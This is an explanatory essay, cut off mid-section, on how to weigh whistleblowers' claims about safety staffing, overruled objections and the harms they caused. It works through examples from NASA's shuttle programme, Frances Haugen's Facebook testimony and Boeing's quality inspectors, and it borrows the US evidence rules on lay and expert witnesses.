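# Weighing whistleblowers' claims about safety staffing and about the harm it caused

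## Three kinds of statement that whistleblowers make

Whistleblowers are people who disclose wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually one that employs them or once did. Their accusations about safety often have two parts. The first is that the people responsible for safety had too few staff, too little money or time, or no power to stop anything. The second is that this lack led to a particular harm, such as a crash or an outbreak of violence. Insiders have made such accusations about NASA, Boeing, Facebook and, in recent years, AI companies. The two parts need different evidence, but whistleblowers usually present them together, sometimes in the same sentence.

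Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, combined them when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. Facebook chose what to show its users largely by predicting which posts they would click on, comment on or share, a method called engagement-based ranking. According to Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), a transcript of the hearing, Haugen told the senators that Facebook had publicly admitted such ranking was dangerous without "integrity and security systems", meaning the tools that find and limit harmful content. She said the company had then failed to introduce those tools in most of the world's languages, and immediately blamed this for "things like ethnic violence in Ethiopia". A few minutes later she said that Ethiopia had a hundred million people who spoke six languages, and that Facebook's tools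 covered two of them.

Anyone with access to Facebook's systems could check the figure of two supported languages. The figure of six must refer to Ethiopia's main languages, since the country has more than eighty. Finding out whether the missing tools led to violence takes much more work, and counting languages is only a small part of it.

### What an insider can see and what an insider must infer

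A resource claim is about how many people or how much money, time or computing power a safety function had. An objection claim is that someone raised a safety concern and others overruled or ignored it. A causal claim is that a shortage or an overruled objection caused a particular harm.

Employees can often see directly what resources a team has and which requests are refused. A product manager knows how many engineers are on her team and how many cases are waiting. An engineer who asks for a delay knows whether the request was refused. Payrolls, budgets, emails and minutes record the same facts, so an outsider with access to these records can sometimes confirm them without relying on the employee's word.

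Nobody observes a cause in this way. Someone who blames a harm on a shortage is comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the safety team had had what it needed. An employee may have a well-founded opinion about the counterfactual, perhaps better founded than any outsider's, but she has to reach it by inference.

The line between these kinds of statement is not always clear. "Our team had nine people" is a count, but "our team was understaffed" compares the count with the work, which is a judgement. A witness may hear a manager refuse a request and still have to guess why. Some causal claims also rest on more than an insider's reasoning. Haugen described an "integrity holdout", a group of users from whom Facebook withheld its protective tools to see what happened. By her account, these people met a more toxic Facebook and used it less. A comparison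 like that is far better evidence than an employee's hunch for a causal claim about how much people use Facebook. But nobody can repeat a space shuttle launch with a larger safety staff to compare the results. Haugen acknowledged the same problem when she argued that outside oversight might make Facebook more profitable in the long run, which she called one of those "counterfactuals that we can't actually test".

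One insider from each of the four settings shows how shortage and harm fit together in practice.

| Organisation | Who spoke | What they said was short | What harm they connected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster contractor Morton Thiokol, in an internal memo of July 1985 | A dedicated team, with top priority, to fix the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets | The possible loss of a flight. The shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 |
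| Boeing | Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, before a House committee in December 2019 | Skilled workers, and time to finish aircraft properly | Manufacturing defects, which he thought might have played a part in the two 737 MAX crashes |
| Facebook | Frances Haugen, before a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 | Staff on safety teams, and safety tools in languages other than English | Ethnic violence in Ethiopia, among other harms |
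| OpenAI | Jan Leike, co-leader of its team on controlling future AI systems, in posts on his resignation in May 2024 | Computing power for his team's research | No past harm. He feared that the company was not on course to make future models safe |

Boisjoly and Leike warned of harm that had not happened yet. Pierson was looking back at two crashes, and Haugen described violence that she believed was under way. The timing matters because someone who writes down a warning before the event cannot have reasoned backwards from the outcome. But even when an early warning comes true, something other than the staffing shortage may have caused the harm.

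### Sorting Haugen's testimony

Haugen's testimony is a good one to practise on because she drew on several sources of knowledge. In her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she said that she joined Facebook in 2019 and worked first as lead product manager for civic misinformation and later on counter-espionage. She also took internal documents, many on subjects outside her job.

The procedure is to break an answer into single assertions, ask how Haugen could know each one, and only then decide what kind of claim it is. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked her whether the head of Instagram had preferred not to know that a child was using the app. Haugen replied by describing a pattern she had noticed. She testified that Facebook often had so few people working on a problem that there was "kind of an implicit discouragement" from building better ways to detect it. She said her last team,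 on counter-espionage, could handle only a third of its known cases at any one time, and knew that even a basic detector would probably turn up many more.

The one-third figure is a claim about resources, based on what she saw as the team's product manager. The discouragement is her interpretation of other people's motives, and by calling it implicit she more or less conceded that nobody had stated it. The extra cases are a modest prediction. If the prediction is right, the team was handling less than a third of the cases that existed. None of this bears directly on children's use of Instagram, which the senator had asked about.

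The same procedure gives these labels for eight statements in Rev's transcript.

| What Haugen told the subcommittee | How she came to it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Her counter-espionage team could handle a third of the cases it knew about | Saw it | Resource |
| About 87% of spending against misinformation went on English, the language of about 9% of users | Read it | Resource |
| In April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, turned down a change to the ranking that would have made the platform "less viral" | Read it | Objection |
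| The publisher BuzzFeed complained that its most successful posts on Facebook were among those it was most ashamed of, and Facebook did nothing | Heard it from others | Objection |
| Zuckerberg turned the change down because staff bonuses depended on the metric it would have lowered | Inferred a motive | Explanation of a refusal |
| Facebook struggles to hire, so it understaffs projects, which causes scandals, which make hiring harder | Inferred a cause | Causal |
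| Missing safety tools are causing ethnic violence in Ethiopia | Inferred a cause | Causal |
| Facebook will go on working on Instagram Kids, a planned version for children that it had just paused | Predicted it | Forecast |

Some of these labels are debatable. "Read it" means only that Haugen could vouch for what a document contained, and she barely did that for the 87% figure. She introduced it as something the *Wall Street Journal* had disclosed and prefaced it with "I believe it's like". Later in the hearing she added that her documents showed a consistent pattern of underinvestment in languages other than English. The document therefore needs checking, while her memory of it hardly matters. BuzzFeed's complaint is harder to classify because she did not say whether she had seen the message itself or only an account of it. She was more careful about data from deleted accounts, saying it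 was her "understanding" that Facebook erases it within about 90 days and stressing that she had not worked on the matter.

Claims about motive need care because the questioner may have suggested the motive. Haugen testified that Zuckerberg would not remove a component called "downstream MSI" from the ranking, even just in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had any effect on the company's main measure of "meaningful social interactions". Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether that meant less money, and Haugen agreed. When Cantwell asked whether anyone had given another reason, Haugen was much more cautious. She said that she did not know for certain, that she and Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had puzzled over the minutes, and that the theory about bonuses was "just our interpretation". The minutes are direct evidence of the refusal, but two intelligent readers' interpretation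 of them is much weaker evidence of the reason for it.

Haugen's description of a cycle of understaffing combines a claim about resources with a claim about causes. She was well placed to notice that Facebook had trouble hiring. She inferred that understaffed projects then caused scandals, and nobody could test that inference as it stands because she named no particular project or scandal.

Facebook responded to Haugen mostly by questioning what she could know. During the hearing, company spokesman Andy Stone posted that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had no direct knowledge of the topic. *Facebook fires back after whistleblower claims* (Fox Business) reports that Lena Pietsch, the company's director of policy communications, afterwards objected that Haugen had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives and had testified "more than six times" that she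 did not work on the subject in question. According to Vice, Samidh Chakrabarti, who had founded Facebook's Civic Integrity team, answered on Twitter that he had been at the company for over six years and had led many such meetings, and he supported her views on regulation and research transparency.

Pietsch had a valid but limited objection. Haugen's testimony relied much more on the documents than on her own work, as Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies* also noted with some regret. Her statements about teenagers relied on other people's research, and her own conclusions from it deserve no special weight. But the documents contain the same words whoever leaks them. The objection also does not apply to her statement about counter-espionage cases, which came from her own team.

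### Ordinary and expert witnesses in American law

American courts must make a similar division when a witness testifies. The Federal Rules of Evidence separate what a witness perceived from what only a specialist can conclude. Rule 602 allows a witness to testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that she has personal knowledge of it, and her own testimony can supply that evidence. The drafting committee explained in a note, reprinted in Justia's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, that a witness to a fact must have had the opportunity to observe it and must actually have observed it.

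Rule 701 allows an ordinary, or "lay", witness to give an opinion as well. The opinion must be rationally based on what she perceived, help the court, and not draw on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. The committee notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) illustrate the limit with a Tennessee case, *State v. Brown*. In that court's view, an ordinary person who has seen blood before may tell the jury that a stain looked like blood. Only a qualified expert may say that bruises around someone's eyes point to a skull injury, because that inference takes training.

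The notes also support some testimony by insiders. Most courts have let the owner or officer of a business testify to its value or projected profits without qualifying as an accountant, because the position brings "particularized knowledge". By that reasoning, a manager could plausibly testify that her team could not keep up with its work, although that goes a little beyond a bare count.

Rule 702 governs causal opinions that need expertise. Under the wording in force since December 2023, as reproduced by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions: the expert's knowledge will help the court, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Judges must examine the expert's reasoning, however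 impressive the expert's credentials. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, adds that under the 2023 amendment they should make sure an expert does not overstate what the method can support.

These rules apply to each piece of testimony separately, so the same person can give both lay and expert testimony. The committee's example is a police officer, who may testify as a lay witness that a defendant behaved suspiciously but must meet the rules on experts to explain that the defendant was using code words for drugs. Haugen had worked on algorithmic products at four technology companies since 2006, and a court might well have accepted her as an expert on how engagement-based ranking spreads content. Adolescent psychiatry and the causes of ethnic violence in Ethiopia are different specialisms.

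These limits apply to trials, so Haugen did not have to keep within them at a Senate hearing. The rules also don't settle what is true. The committee notes quote an appeals court as saying that an expert's opinion must be reliable, which is a lower standard than being correct, so a judge may properly admit a causal opinion that later proves wrong. People weighing a whistleblower's claims can still follow the rules in asking what each statement is based on before asking how credible the speaker seems.

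### Two errors

Confirming a whistleblower's figure does not confirm the claim about what caused the harm. Suppose an auditor found that Facebook's safety tools did cover only two of Ethiopia's main languages. That would not show that Haugen was right about the violence, and her own testimony gives reasons to doubt it. She told the senators that Facebook catches three to five per cent of hate speech and that its automated systems would never catch more than 10 to 20 per cent. She called the strategy of building tools language by language "doomed to fail" and wanted Facebook to change how it ranks content instead. If she was right, tools in four more languages might have prevented little, and the ranking is a more likely cause than the shortage.

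Lawyers know this error well. The notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition of the Federal Rules of Evidence list grounds for doubting an expert, including an unjustified leap "from an accepted premise to an unfounded conclusion" and failure to account for obvious alternative explanations.

A mild case comes from the fact-checking site Snopes, whose reporters alerted Facebook to a suspicious political group in October 2020. The group's four administrators appeared to be fake accounts run from abroad, and it had recruited an unwitting woman in Kentucky as a moderator. Facebook took nearly a week to answer. A year later, after Haugen had described the Civic Integrity team as understaffed, Snopes suggested that understaffing might explain the delay. That is possible, but Snopes did not show that the inquiry ever reached that team. The same article also used Haugen's disclosures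 to offer a different explanation for Facebook's handling of the group, that the company avoided swift action for the sake of growth. More staff would clear a backlog but do little about a reluctance to act. Snopes hedged with "may" and "perhaps", but readers who repeat such an explanation tend to drop the hedges.

Companies make the same mistake when they treat high safety spending or staffing as proof that they caused no harm. Later in October 2021, Facebook answered the charge that it put profit before safety by citing $13 billion of investment and over 40,000 people, as Fortune (2021) reported. Such figures, whether high or low, don't prove whether harm occurred.

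The other error is to reject the number because the causal claim failed. Platformer pointed out that teenagers may face a mental health crisis for many reasons, including inequality, insecure housing and the threat of climate change. Suppose researchers showed that these causes fully explained the crisis, and that Haugen's claims about Instagram and teenagers were wrong. That would be no reason to reject her figure for the counter-espionage team, which doesn't depend on those claims.

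The best-known American case on expert evidence, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, illustrates the distinction. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. After the Supreme Court sent the case back in 1993, the appeals court found the testimony of the plaintiffs' experts inadmissible, and the plaintiffs lost. According to the National Academies manual, the experts had done their research on causation solely for the litigation, nobody had peer-reviewed it, and they had not explained their methods. These are all defects in the causal argument, and they give no reason to doubt that the mothers had taken the drug.

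This second error has a reasonable basis. Someone who badly overstates a cause may also be careless with figures, so the overstatement is some reason to trust a figure less when it rests on her word alone. The remedy is to check the figure against a payroll, a budget or a colleague's account. This is worth doing even if the harm had another cause, because a counter-espionage team that can handle only a third of its known cases leaves the rest waiting, whether or not they lead to harm.

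## Checking a claim about headcount, budget or time

A payroll or a budget can confirm a resource claim only if it covers the same people, money and dates as the claim. Critics and organisations often give different figures for what sounds like the same thing, and both may be quoting correctly. It helps to do the checks below in order, because someone who looks for a figure before deciding what to count can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want.

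1. Settle what the claim counts. It may be people, planned jobs, hours, dollars, or tasks such as inspections.
2. Find the denominator, the total against which to measure the figure. This may be the whole staff, but the amount of work to be done is often more informative.
3. Fix the start and end dates.
4. Find out whether the work ended or moved to another team. If it moved, ask how much time the new team had for it.
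5. Look for a contemporaneous document, meaning a record that someone made at the time, before anyone knew the outcome.
6. Get the organisation's own figure.
7. Compare the two figures and see whether they measure the same thing.

Haugen's figure for her counter-espionage team, a third of its known cases, is simple to check this way. She said what she was counting and against what total, and she tied the figure to her last team at the company, which gives a rough period. A case log from those months would be the document to look for. If Facebook replied that it had doubled its security staff, both claims could be true, because hers is about cases and Facebook's would be about people.

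### NASA's safety staff before Challenger

President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission after the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986. One chapter of the commission's report, "The Silent Safety Program", covers NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance staff. The commission found that NASA had cut this staff at its headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's booster rockets, and that Marshall's safety staff was shrinking while the shuttle was flying more often.

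The result at headquarters depends heavily on what one counts. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. One of the 20 spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, which together made about a third of one full-time job. The figure of 20 was therefore correct for the size of the office but very misleading as a measure of how much attention the shuttle got from it.

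Marshall's safety staffing is best compared with the number of flights, because an increase in flights would have stretched even a staff of constant size. The shuttle had flown nine times by January 1984, and it flew sixteen more missions in the next two years, counting Challenger's last. NASA had declared the shuttle operational in 1982, and the commission thought that managers then expected "routine" flights to need less safety work. It considered this reasoning faulty because more flights meant more hardware to process and more faults to track before the next launch.

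The claim is weakest on the size of the cut, because the commission's chapter gives no headcount for Marshall's safety staff before or after the reductions, only the phrase "net attrition". The source was an April 1986 interview with Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance. Bunn was well placed to know how many people he had lost, but he was speaking about his own office after the accident, when a staff shortage would have been a welcome explanation for what the office had missed. Staff lists from 1982 and 1985 would have been better evidence because they would have shown whether the office lost a tenth of its people or half.

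A headcount of safety engineers across the whole agency would not have filled the gap. The Johnson Space Center in Houston had many engineers working on safety, both NASA employees and contractors, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. NASA could therefore have had plenty of safety engineers overall and still too few who understood the boosters.

The commission also described a case in which much of a safety panel's work stopped after a merger, though the change would look like a transfer on an organisation chart. The Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel, whose members included astronauts, engineers and project managers, met 24 times from 1974 to 1978 to look for hazards to crews and advise the programme's managers. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another safety group. The commission found that the other group had taken on neither the panel's members nor its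 functions, and that the shuttle programme then had no focal point for flight safety.

### The shuttle's budget and workforce before Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) has far better figures than the report on the first loss, including budgets and staff counts for each year of the preceding decade. These figures can support several true statements about the same period, some of which sound much more alarming than others.

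| What is counted | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle budget request, in the dollars of each year | $4.13 billion (1993) | $3.21 billion (2003) | −22% |
| Shuttle budget after inflation | "Past decade" | | About −40%, by the board's estimate |
| NASA's whole budget after inflation | $17.06 billion (1993) | $14.87 billion (2002) | −13% |
| Everyone working on the shuttle | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 (2002) | −42% |
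| NASA employees working on the shuttle | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) | −55% |
| Contractors working on the shuttle | 26,310 (1993) | 15,744 (2002) | −40% |
| NASA headquarters staff working on the shuttle | 120 (1993) | 12 (2002) | −90% |

Someone defending NASA could pick other dates and report an increase. Between 1998 and 2002, planned spending on the shuttle rose 12 per cent, from $2.91 billion to $3.27 billion. After inflation the rise was about 5 per cent, using the price changes implied by the board's table of NASA's total budget. A comparison that starts in 1998 leaves out most of the steep cuts, which came in the first half of the 1990s.

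The board's own figure of 40 per cent also depends on which years are compared. Adjusting planned spending in 1993 and 2002 for the same price changes gives a fall of about 32 per cent. The difference may arise because the board's chart of shuttle spending begins in 1991, or the board may have used another measure of inflation. Either way, the budget shrank a lot, but a careful writer would give the years along with the percentage.

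A budget also has several versions. The president requests a sum, Congress appropriates one, and NASA then draws up an operating plan that can move money elsewhere. In 1997 Congress gave the shuttle all of the $3.15 billion requested, but NASA transferred $190 million of it to the International Space Station. Someone who checked only the appropriation would have found no cut that year. In 1994 Congress appropriated $417 million less than the request, mainly because it had cancelled a new booster motor. Some of the fall in the budget after 1993 therefore came from ending a project rather than from cutting everyday work.

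The staffing table can mislead readers who look at only one site. The number of contractors at the Kennedy Space Center dropped from 7,208 in 1996 to 539 in 1997, a fall of more than 90 per cent, while the number at Johnson almost doubled. NASA had handed much of the shuttle's operation to United Space Alliance under a contract that Johnson managed, and it began to count all of the company's employees under Johnson, wherever they worked. The total number of contractors fell by about 18 per cent that year.

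Official reports can contain errors too. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a NASA review of 1994–95 concluded that the agency could safely remove another 5,900 people from the shuttle workforce, "just under 13 percent of the total". But the board's own table lists 25,346 people for 1995, and 5,900 is about 23 per cent of that. The number of jobs is sound, because the workforce shrank by 5,870 over the next two years. The percentage is probably wrong or refers to a larger total. The board's text also gives staff numbers for 1994 that its table lists under 1995. Neither error changes the trend, but anyone quoting the 13 per cent would understate the cut by nearly half.

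NASA did cut the shuttle's workforce by two-fifths, but none of these figures is for safety staff alone, so a whistleblower who claimed that safety staff were cut by two-fifths would need another source. *Panelist Faults NASA Cutbacks* (Pianin, 2003) reported that the board member drafting this part believed budget cuts had led to fewer safety personnel, although the board had found no evidence that the cuts led directly to the disaster. This supports the claim that safety staffing fell but doesn't establish by how much.

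In 1994 Daniel Goldin, NASA's head, dismissed warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap". NASA had long used two engineering teams at Kennedy Space Center, one of government employees and one of contractors, to check each other's work. In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton to object that the agency was dismantling this arrangement to save money. His account is consistent with the staff table, which shows that the number of NASA employees working on the shuttle at Kennedy fell from 1,018 in 1995 to 615 in 2002.

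Some of their work, though, had moved to the contractor United Space Alliance, which the new contract made responsible for inspections that NASA employees had previously done. The inspections continued, but Garcia's complaint was about losing the independent second team, and the transfer doesn't address that loss.

By early 2000 NASA's leaders had accepted much of the critics' view. Studies from inside and outside the agency had found that buyouts and downsizing left "serious skill imbalances and an overtaxed core workforce", and NASA stopped the reductions and announced that it would hire several hundred people. This is strong evidence for the shortage because NASA reversed its own earlier position three years before the accident could have influenced anyone's judgement.

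### Facebook's Civic Integrity team

The dispute at Facebook was mostly about whether the company had eliminated a team or moved its staff. The Civic Integrity team dealt with misuse of the platform around elections. Riley (2021) reported in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* that the team had 300 members and that Facebook disbanded it in early December 2020, while efforts to discredit the US presidential election were intensifying. Haugen, a former member, told Congress that the company was "basically dissolving our community". Facebook said it had reassigned the staff.

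These accounts are compatible. Riley himself wrote that the experts were "dispersed elsewhere", and Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* says that the company folded the team into a group that became known as Central Integrity. Critics were counting teams, and there was one fewer, while the company was counting employees, who still had jobs, so agreeing on who was employed might not have settled the dispute.

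The main safety question is how much time people spent on election problems before and after the change, which can't be worked out from the words "disbanded" or "reassigned". Answering it would require a list of the 300 from November 2020, another from a few months later, and a record of what each person was working on. The available accounts only hint at the answer, though some of the work evidently stopped and some continued. According to reporting excerpted by Nieman Lab, many people who had worked on the election were exhausted and took leave or moved to other jobs, and Facebook withdrew many of the measures it had introduced for the campaign. But Riley reported that a "war room" set up for the November vote stayed open until after the inauguration in January.

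Former employees also told reporters that management had broken up the team because it was tired of the team's criticism. A staff list could not confirm this claim, because it is about motive.

Facebook replied to its critics with much larger numbers. It told Riley that more than 40 teams had spent over two years preparing for the 2020 election, and in the same month it cited the totals mentioned earlier, more than 40,000 people and $13 billion. A team of 300 is less than one per cent of 40,000, so Facebook could have dismissed everyone in Civic Integrity and still reported roughly 40,000 people working on safety. That makes the total almost useless for judging what happened to the team. Cuts to one team would also be little evidence of whether Facebook's overall effort was growing.

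Readers can't judge the $13 billion without knowing which years it covers. Nieman Lab gives Facebook's 2020 revenue as $85.9 billion. If the company had spent the whole $13 billion in a single year, that would be about 15 per cent of 2020 revenue. Spread evenly over five years, it would be about 3 per cent of 2020 revenue each year. The 40,000 also needs a definition, because a person reviewing posts one at a time and an engineer designing a detection system each count as one.

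Facebook also told Riley that it had removed more than 5 billion fake accounts in 2020 and more than 265,000 pieces of content that broke its rules on interfering with voters. These figures describe its systems' output, not its resources. They might reflect a well-staffed operation, a large amount of abuse, or both, so they can't show whether a particular team had enough people.

Dates can also reconcile conflicting claims about a team's size. Bloomberg reports that when Mark Zuckerberg agreed to create the integrity team in 2018, he did not at first give it any more headcount, so a small group had to divide its time between building election tools and policing harmful political content. Two years later the team had 300 people. A critic who says the team was understaffed in 2018 and a spokesperson who says it was large in 2020 could both be right. The claim that Zuckerberg initially refused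 more headcount is plausible, but it rests on one unnamed former employee who took part in the discussions. A 2018 hiring request with the answer written on it would confirm it.

Haugen said that 87 per cent of Facebook's spending against misinformation was for English, but the earlier reporting applies that figure to a country and to a narrower budget. The *New York Times*, in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, described an internal document on resource allocation which showed that 87 per cent of the company's budget for "time spent on classifying misinformation" went to the United States and 13 per cent to the rest of the world, while North Americans made up 10 per cent of daily users.

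The percentage matches, but the split is by country, not language. Money for English posts in Britain or India would fall in the 13 per cent, and money for Spanish posts in Texas would fall in the 87. The budget also covers only the time spent classifying misinformation, not all spending on it. Haugen's larger point still holds, because on the newspaper's figures Facebook was allocating roughly sixty times as much of this budget per daily user to the United States as to everywhere else. But these figures do not show how little the company spent on any particular language, and her argument about Ethiopia depends on that.

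Facebook ranked countries differently in other internal records. The Verge, also quoted by Nieman Lab, reported that Facebook sorted countries into tiers for protecting elections and put Brazil, India and the United States in the top tier. All three got war rooms and continuous monitoring. So India could be in the top tier for election protection and still share 13 per cent of the classification budget with most of the world.

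### Boeing's quality inspectors

Boeing's quality inspectors check and sign off the work of the mechanics who build its aircraft. In late 2018 the company told District 751 of the International Association of Machinists, the union for its factories around Seattle, that it planned to eliminate thousands of these checks. According to the union's newspaper, quoted by GeekWire, Boeing estimated in a PowerPoint presentation that the plan would affect 451 quality-assurance jobs in 2019 and "potentially a similar amount in 2020".

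The company's own figure agreed with the union's. Gates's *Boeing revamps quality control* (*Seattle Times*, January 2019) reported that Boeing said it would cut about 450 inspector positions that year and might cut a similar number the next. The region had just over 3,000 inspectors, so the full plan would have removed nearly a third of them. Disputed staffing figures are rarely this well supported. Later accounts tended to omit that Boeing had described the second year's cuts only as a possibility. The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors*, for example, describes a plan to cut roughly 900.

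The two sides disagreed about what cutting a position would mean. Jon Holden, the union's district president, feared layoffs. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, Boeing's vice president of quality, said displaced inspectors would move to other work and that he foresaw no job losses, because the company was raising production and hiring. Both could have been right about the plan. If 450 inspectors became mechanics, Boeing would employ as many people as before but have 450 fewer inspectors. The number of jobs mattered most to the union's members, but passengers have more at stake in the number of inspections, which can't be found in payroll records.

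Boeing could cut inspections without reducing the number of inspectors. Gonzalez-Beltran wanted inspectors to check some tasks once in every 100 or 1,000 parts instead of every time, with mechanics verifying their own work in between. He argued that new tools made mistakes less likely and that inspections caught at best 87 per cent of defects. An internal document listed another benefit, that mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector.

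Boeing's figures showed 20 per cent fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017, which it offered as evidence that quality was improving. Inspectors told Gates that managers were pressing them to have faults fixed without writing them up, and another inspector told The Herald that the numbers had improved only because inspectors weren't identifying the defects. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft manufacture, had recently confirmed a whistleblower's complaint that employees at Boeing's Everett plant had reworked wiring without recording it, and noted an earlier confirmed complaint of the same kind. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases. The two confirmed complaints prove that the practice existed but not how common it was, so it is safest to read the 20 per cent as a fall in recorded defects. One inspector also doubted the figures because newly hired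 mechanics were replacing experienced ones.

The FAA was less supportive than Boeing suggested. Gonzalez-Beltran told Gates that the FAA "endorse and understand this", but an FAA spokesman said only that the rules on inspection had not changed and that the agency would monitor Boeing's progress. Letters that became public years later show that the FAA had objected. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), a memo by the majority's staff, quotes a letter of November 2017 in which the FAA told Boeing that replacing inspections with "verifications", which relied on data instead of a physical check, was "not acceptable". In May 2021 the agency wrote that Boeing had wrongly given inspection authority to manufacturing staff without the right training. It had also found no process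 describing how Boeing justified removing mandatory inspections.

These letters show that some of the work moved to the mechanics rather than ending. The FAA found that some of the mechanics who took it on were not qualified to do it. That is a more serious criticism than a fall in headcount, and counting inspectors would not have revealed it.

John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, offered a different measure, the number of mechanics per inspector. In a March 2024 deposition quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he said that Boeing's Seattle-area factories assigned one inspector to every nine mechanics until he left them in 2010. At the company's plant in Charleston, South Carolina, where he worked until 2017, he said he had seen times when one inspector was trying to cover 50 to 100. Unlike a headcount, this ratio accounts for workload. But Barnett compared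 a normal assignment at one site with the worst moments at another, and finding Charleston's usual ratio would require its shift rosters.

Most, if not all, of the planned job cuts never took place. Gates (2024), in *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*, reported that Boeing did not carry out its plan to eliminate 900 positions, because of union opposition and in the aftermath of two fatal 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024, ten days after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing said that it "did not reduce these (900) inspector roles" and that it had reinstated any checks removed under the plan. In a message to employees, printed in AviationPros' *Boeing Announces Immediate Actions to Strengthen Quality*, it added that the number of inspectors in its commercial aircraft division had grown by 20 per cent since 2019.

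That increase does not contradict the 2019 plan, since a company can intend to cut jobs and later add them. The 20 per cent can't be applied to the earlier total of 3,000 inspectors, because that total covers only those around Seattle and the percentage covers the whole division, including Charleston. To know whether each aircraft got more attention, we would also need the number of aircraft in production and the number of checks on each.

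The union's account is harder to reconcile with Boeing's. On an undated page, the IAM says that Boeing eliminated thousands of inspections and later restored important ones, which led to the recall of many "laid-off inspectors". If Boeing never reduced the roles, it is not clear why it had inspectors to recall. The union gives no reason for the layoffs, and a fall in production could have caused them without changing the number of positions in the quality plan. Boeing may also have been counting roles while the union was counting people. Personnel records showing the date of each layoff and the reason for it would settle the question.

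Accounts of the inspections also conflict. Boeing said it had reinstated every check removed under the plan. Five months later, the Senate subcommittee's staff reported an anonymous whistleblower's view that Boeing had restored many inspections but that some processes still lacked one. The staff listed the matter among their unanswered questions. In September 2024, a further memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations said Boeing's procedures continued to raise questions about the qualifications and independence of the people doing inspections.

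### How the claims came out

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NASA cut safety staff at headquarters and Marshall before Challenger | Confirmed | The presidential commission found that it had, but gave no headcount, so the size of the cut is unknown |
| The shuttle workforce fell by about two-fifths between 1993 and 2002 | Confirmed | NASA's yearly counts give 30,091 and 17,462 |
| Kennedy lost over 90% of its shuttle contractors in a year | Confirmed, but with a different meaning | NASA began to count most of them under Johnson |
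| NASA cut the shuttle's safety staff by two-fifths in the 1990s | Impossible to settle | The yearly counts do not separate safety staff from everyone else |
| Facebook disbanded Civic Integrity | Confirmed, but with a different meaning | The team ceased to exist, and its members went to other teams |
| Facebook did much less election work after December 2020 | Impossible to settle | It would take records of what the 300 people did before and after |
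| Zuckerberg at first refused the integrity team more staff | Impossible to settle | The account comes from one unnamed former employee |
| 87% of Facebook's misinformation spending went on English | Confirmed, but with a different meaning | The figure was the United States' share of a budget for classifying misinformation |
| Boeing was going to cut 900 inspectors | Confirmed, but with a different meaning | Boeing planned about 450 cuts and possibly as many again, then dropped the plan |
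| Boeing has restored every inspection it removed | Impossible to settle | Boeing says that it has, an anonymous whistleblower disagrees, and Senate staff could not tell |

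## Checking a claim that a safety objection was overruled

"They were warned" can mean that an engineer described the exact failure to the person in charge the night before it happened, or that an engineer complained to a colleague years earlier that standards were slipping. Five questions help to tell such cases apart.

1. Did someone object before the harm happened?
2. Did the objection concern the hazard that later did the damage?
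3. Did it reach a person who could act on it?
4. What reason did that person give for refusing?
5. Does a record from the time survive?

The reason for refusing matters because an organisation can overrule an objection on sensible grounds and still turn out to be wrong.

### The night before Challenger's launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary behind it. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, its engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that cold, stiff rubber would move too slowly to seal the joints.

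That evening they put their case to NASA managers in a long teleconference, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas had leaked past primary seals and turned the grease behind them jet black.

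NASA's managers had technical reasons for resisting. Gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold was not obviously the cause. When asked to quantify his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA's Marshall centre, argued that the secondary ring would seal if the primary ring was slow. He also cited two tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30°F, though in a test device, not a real joint. And he objected to creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. NASA officials later explained that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

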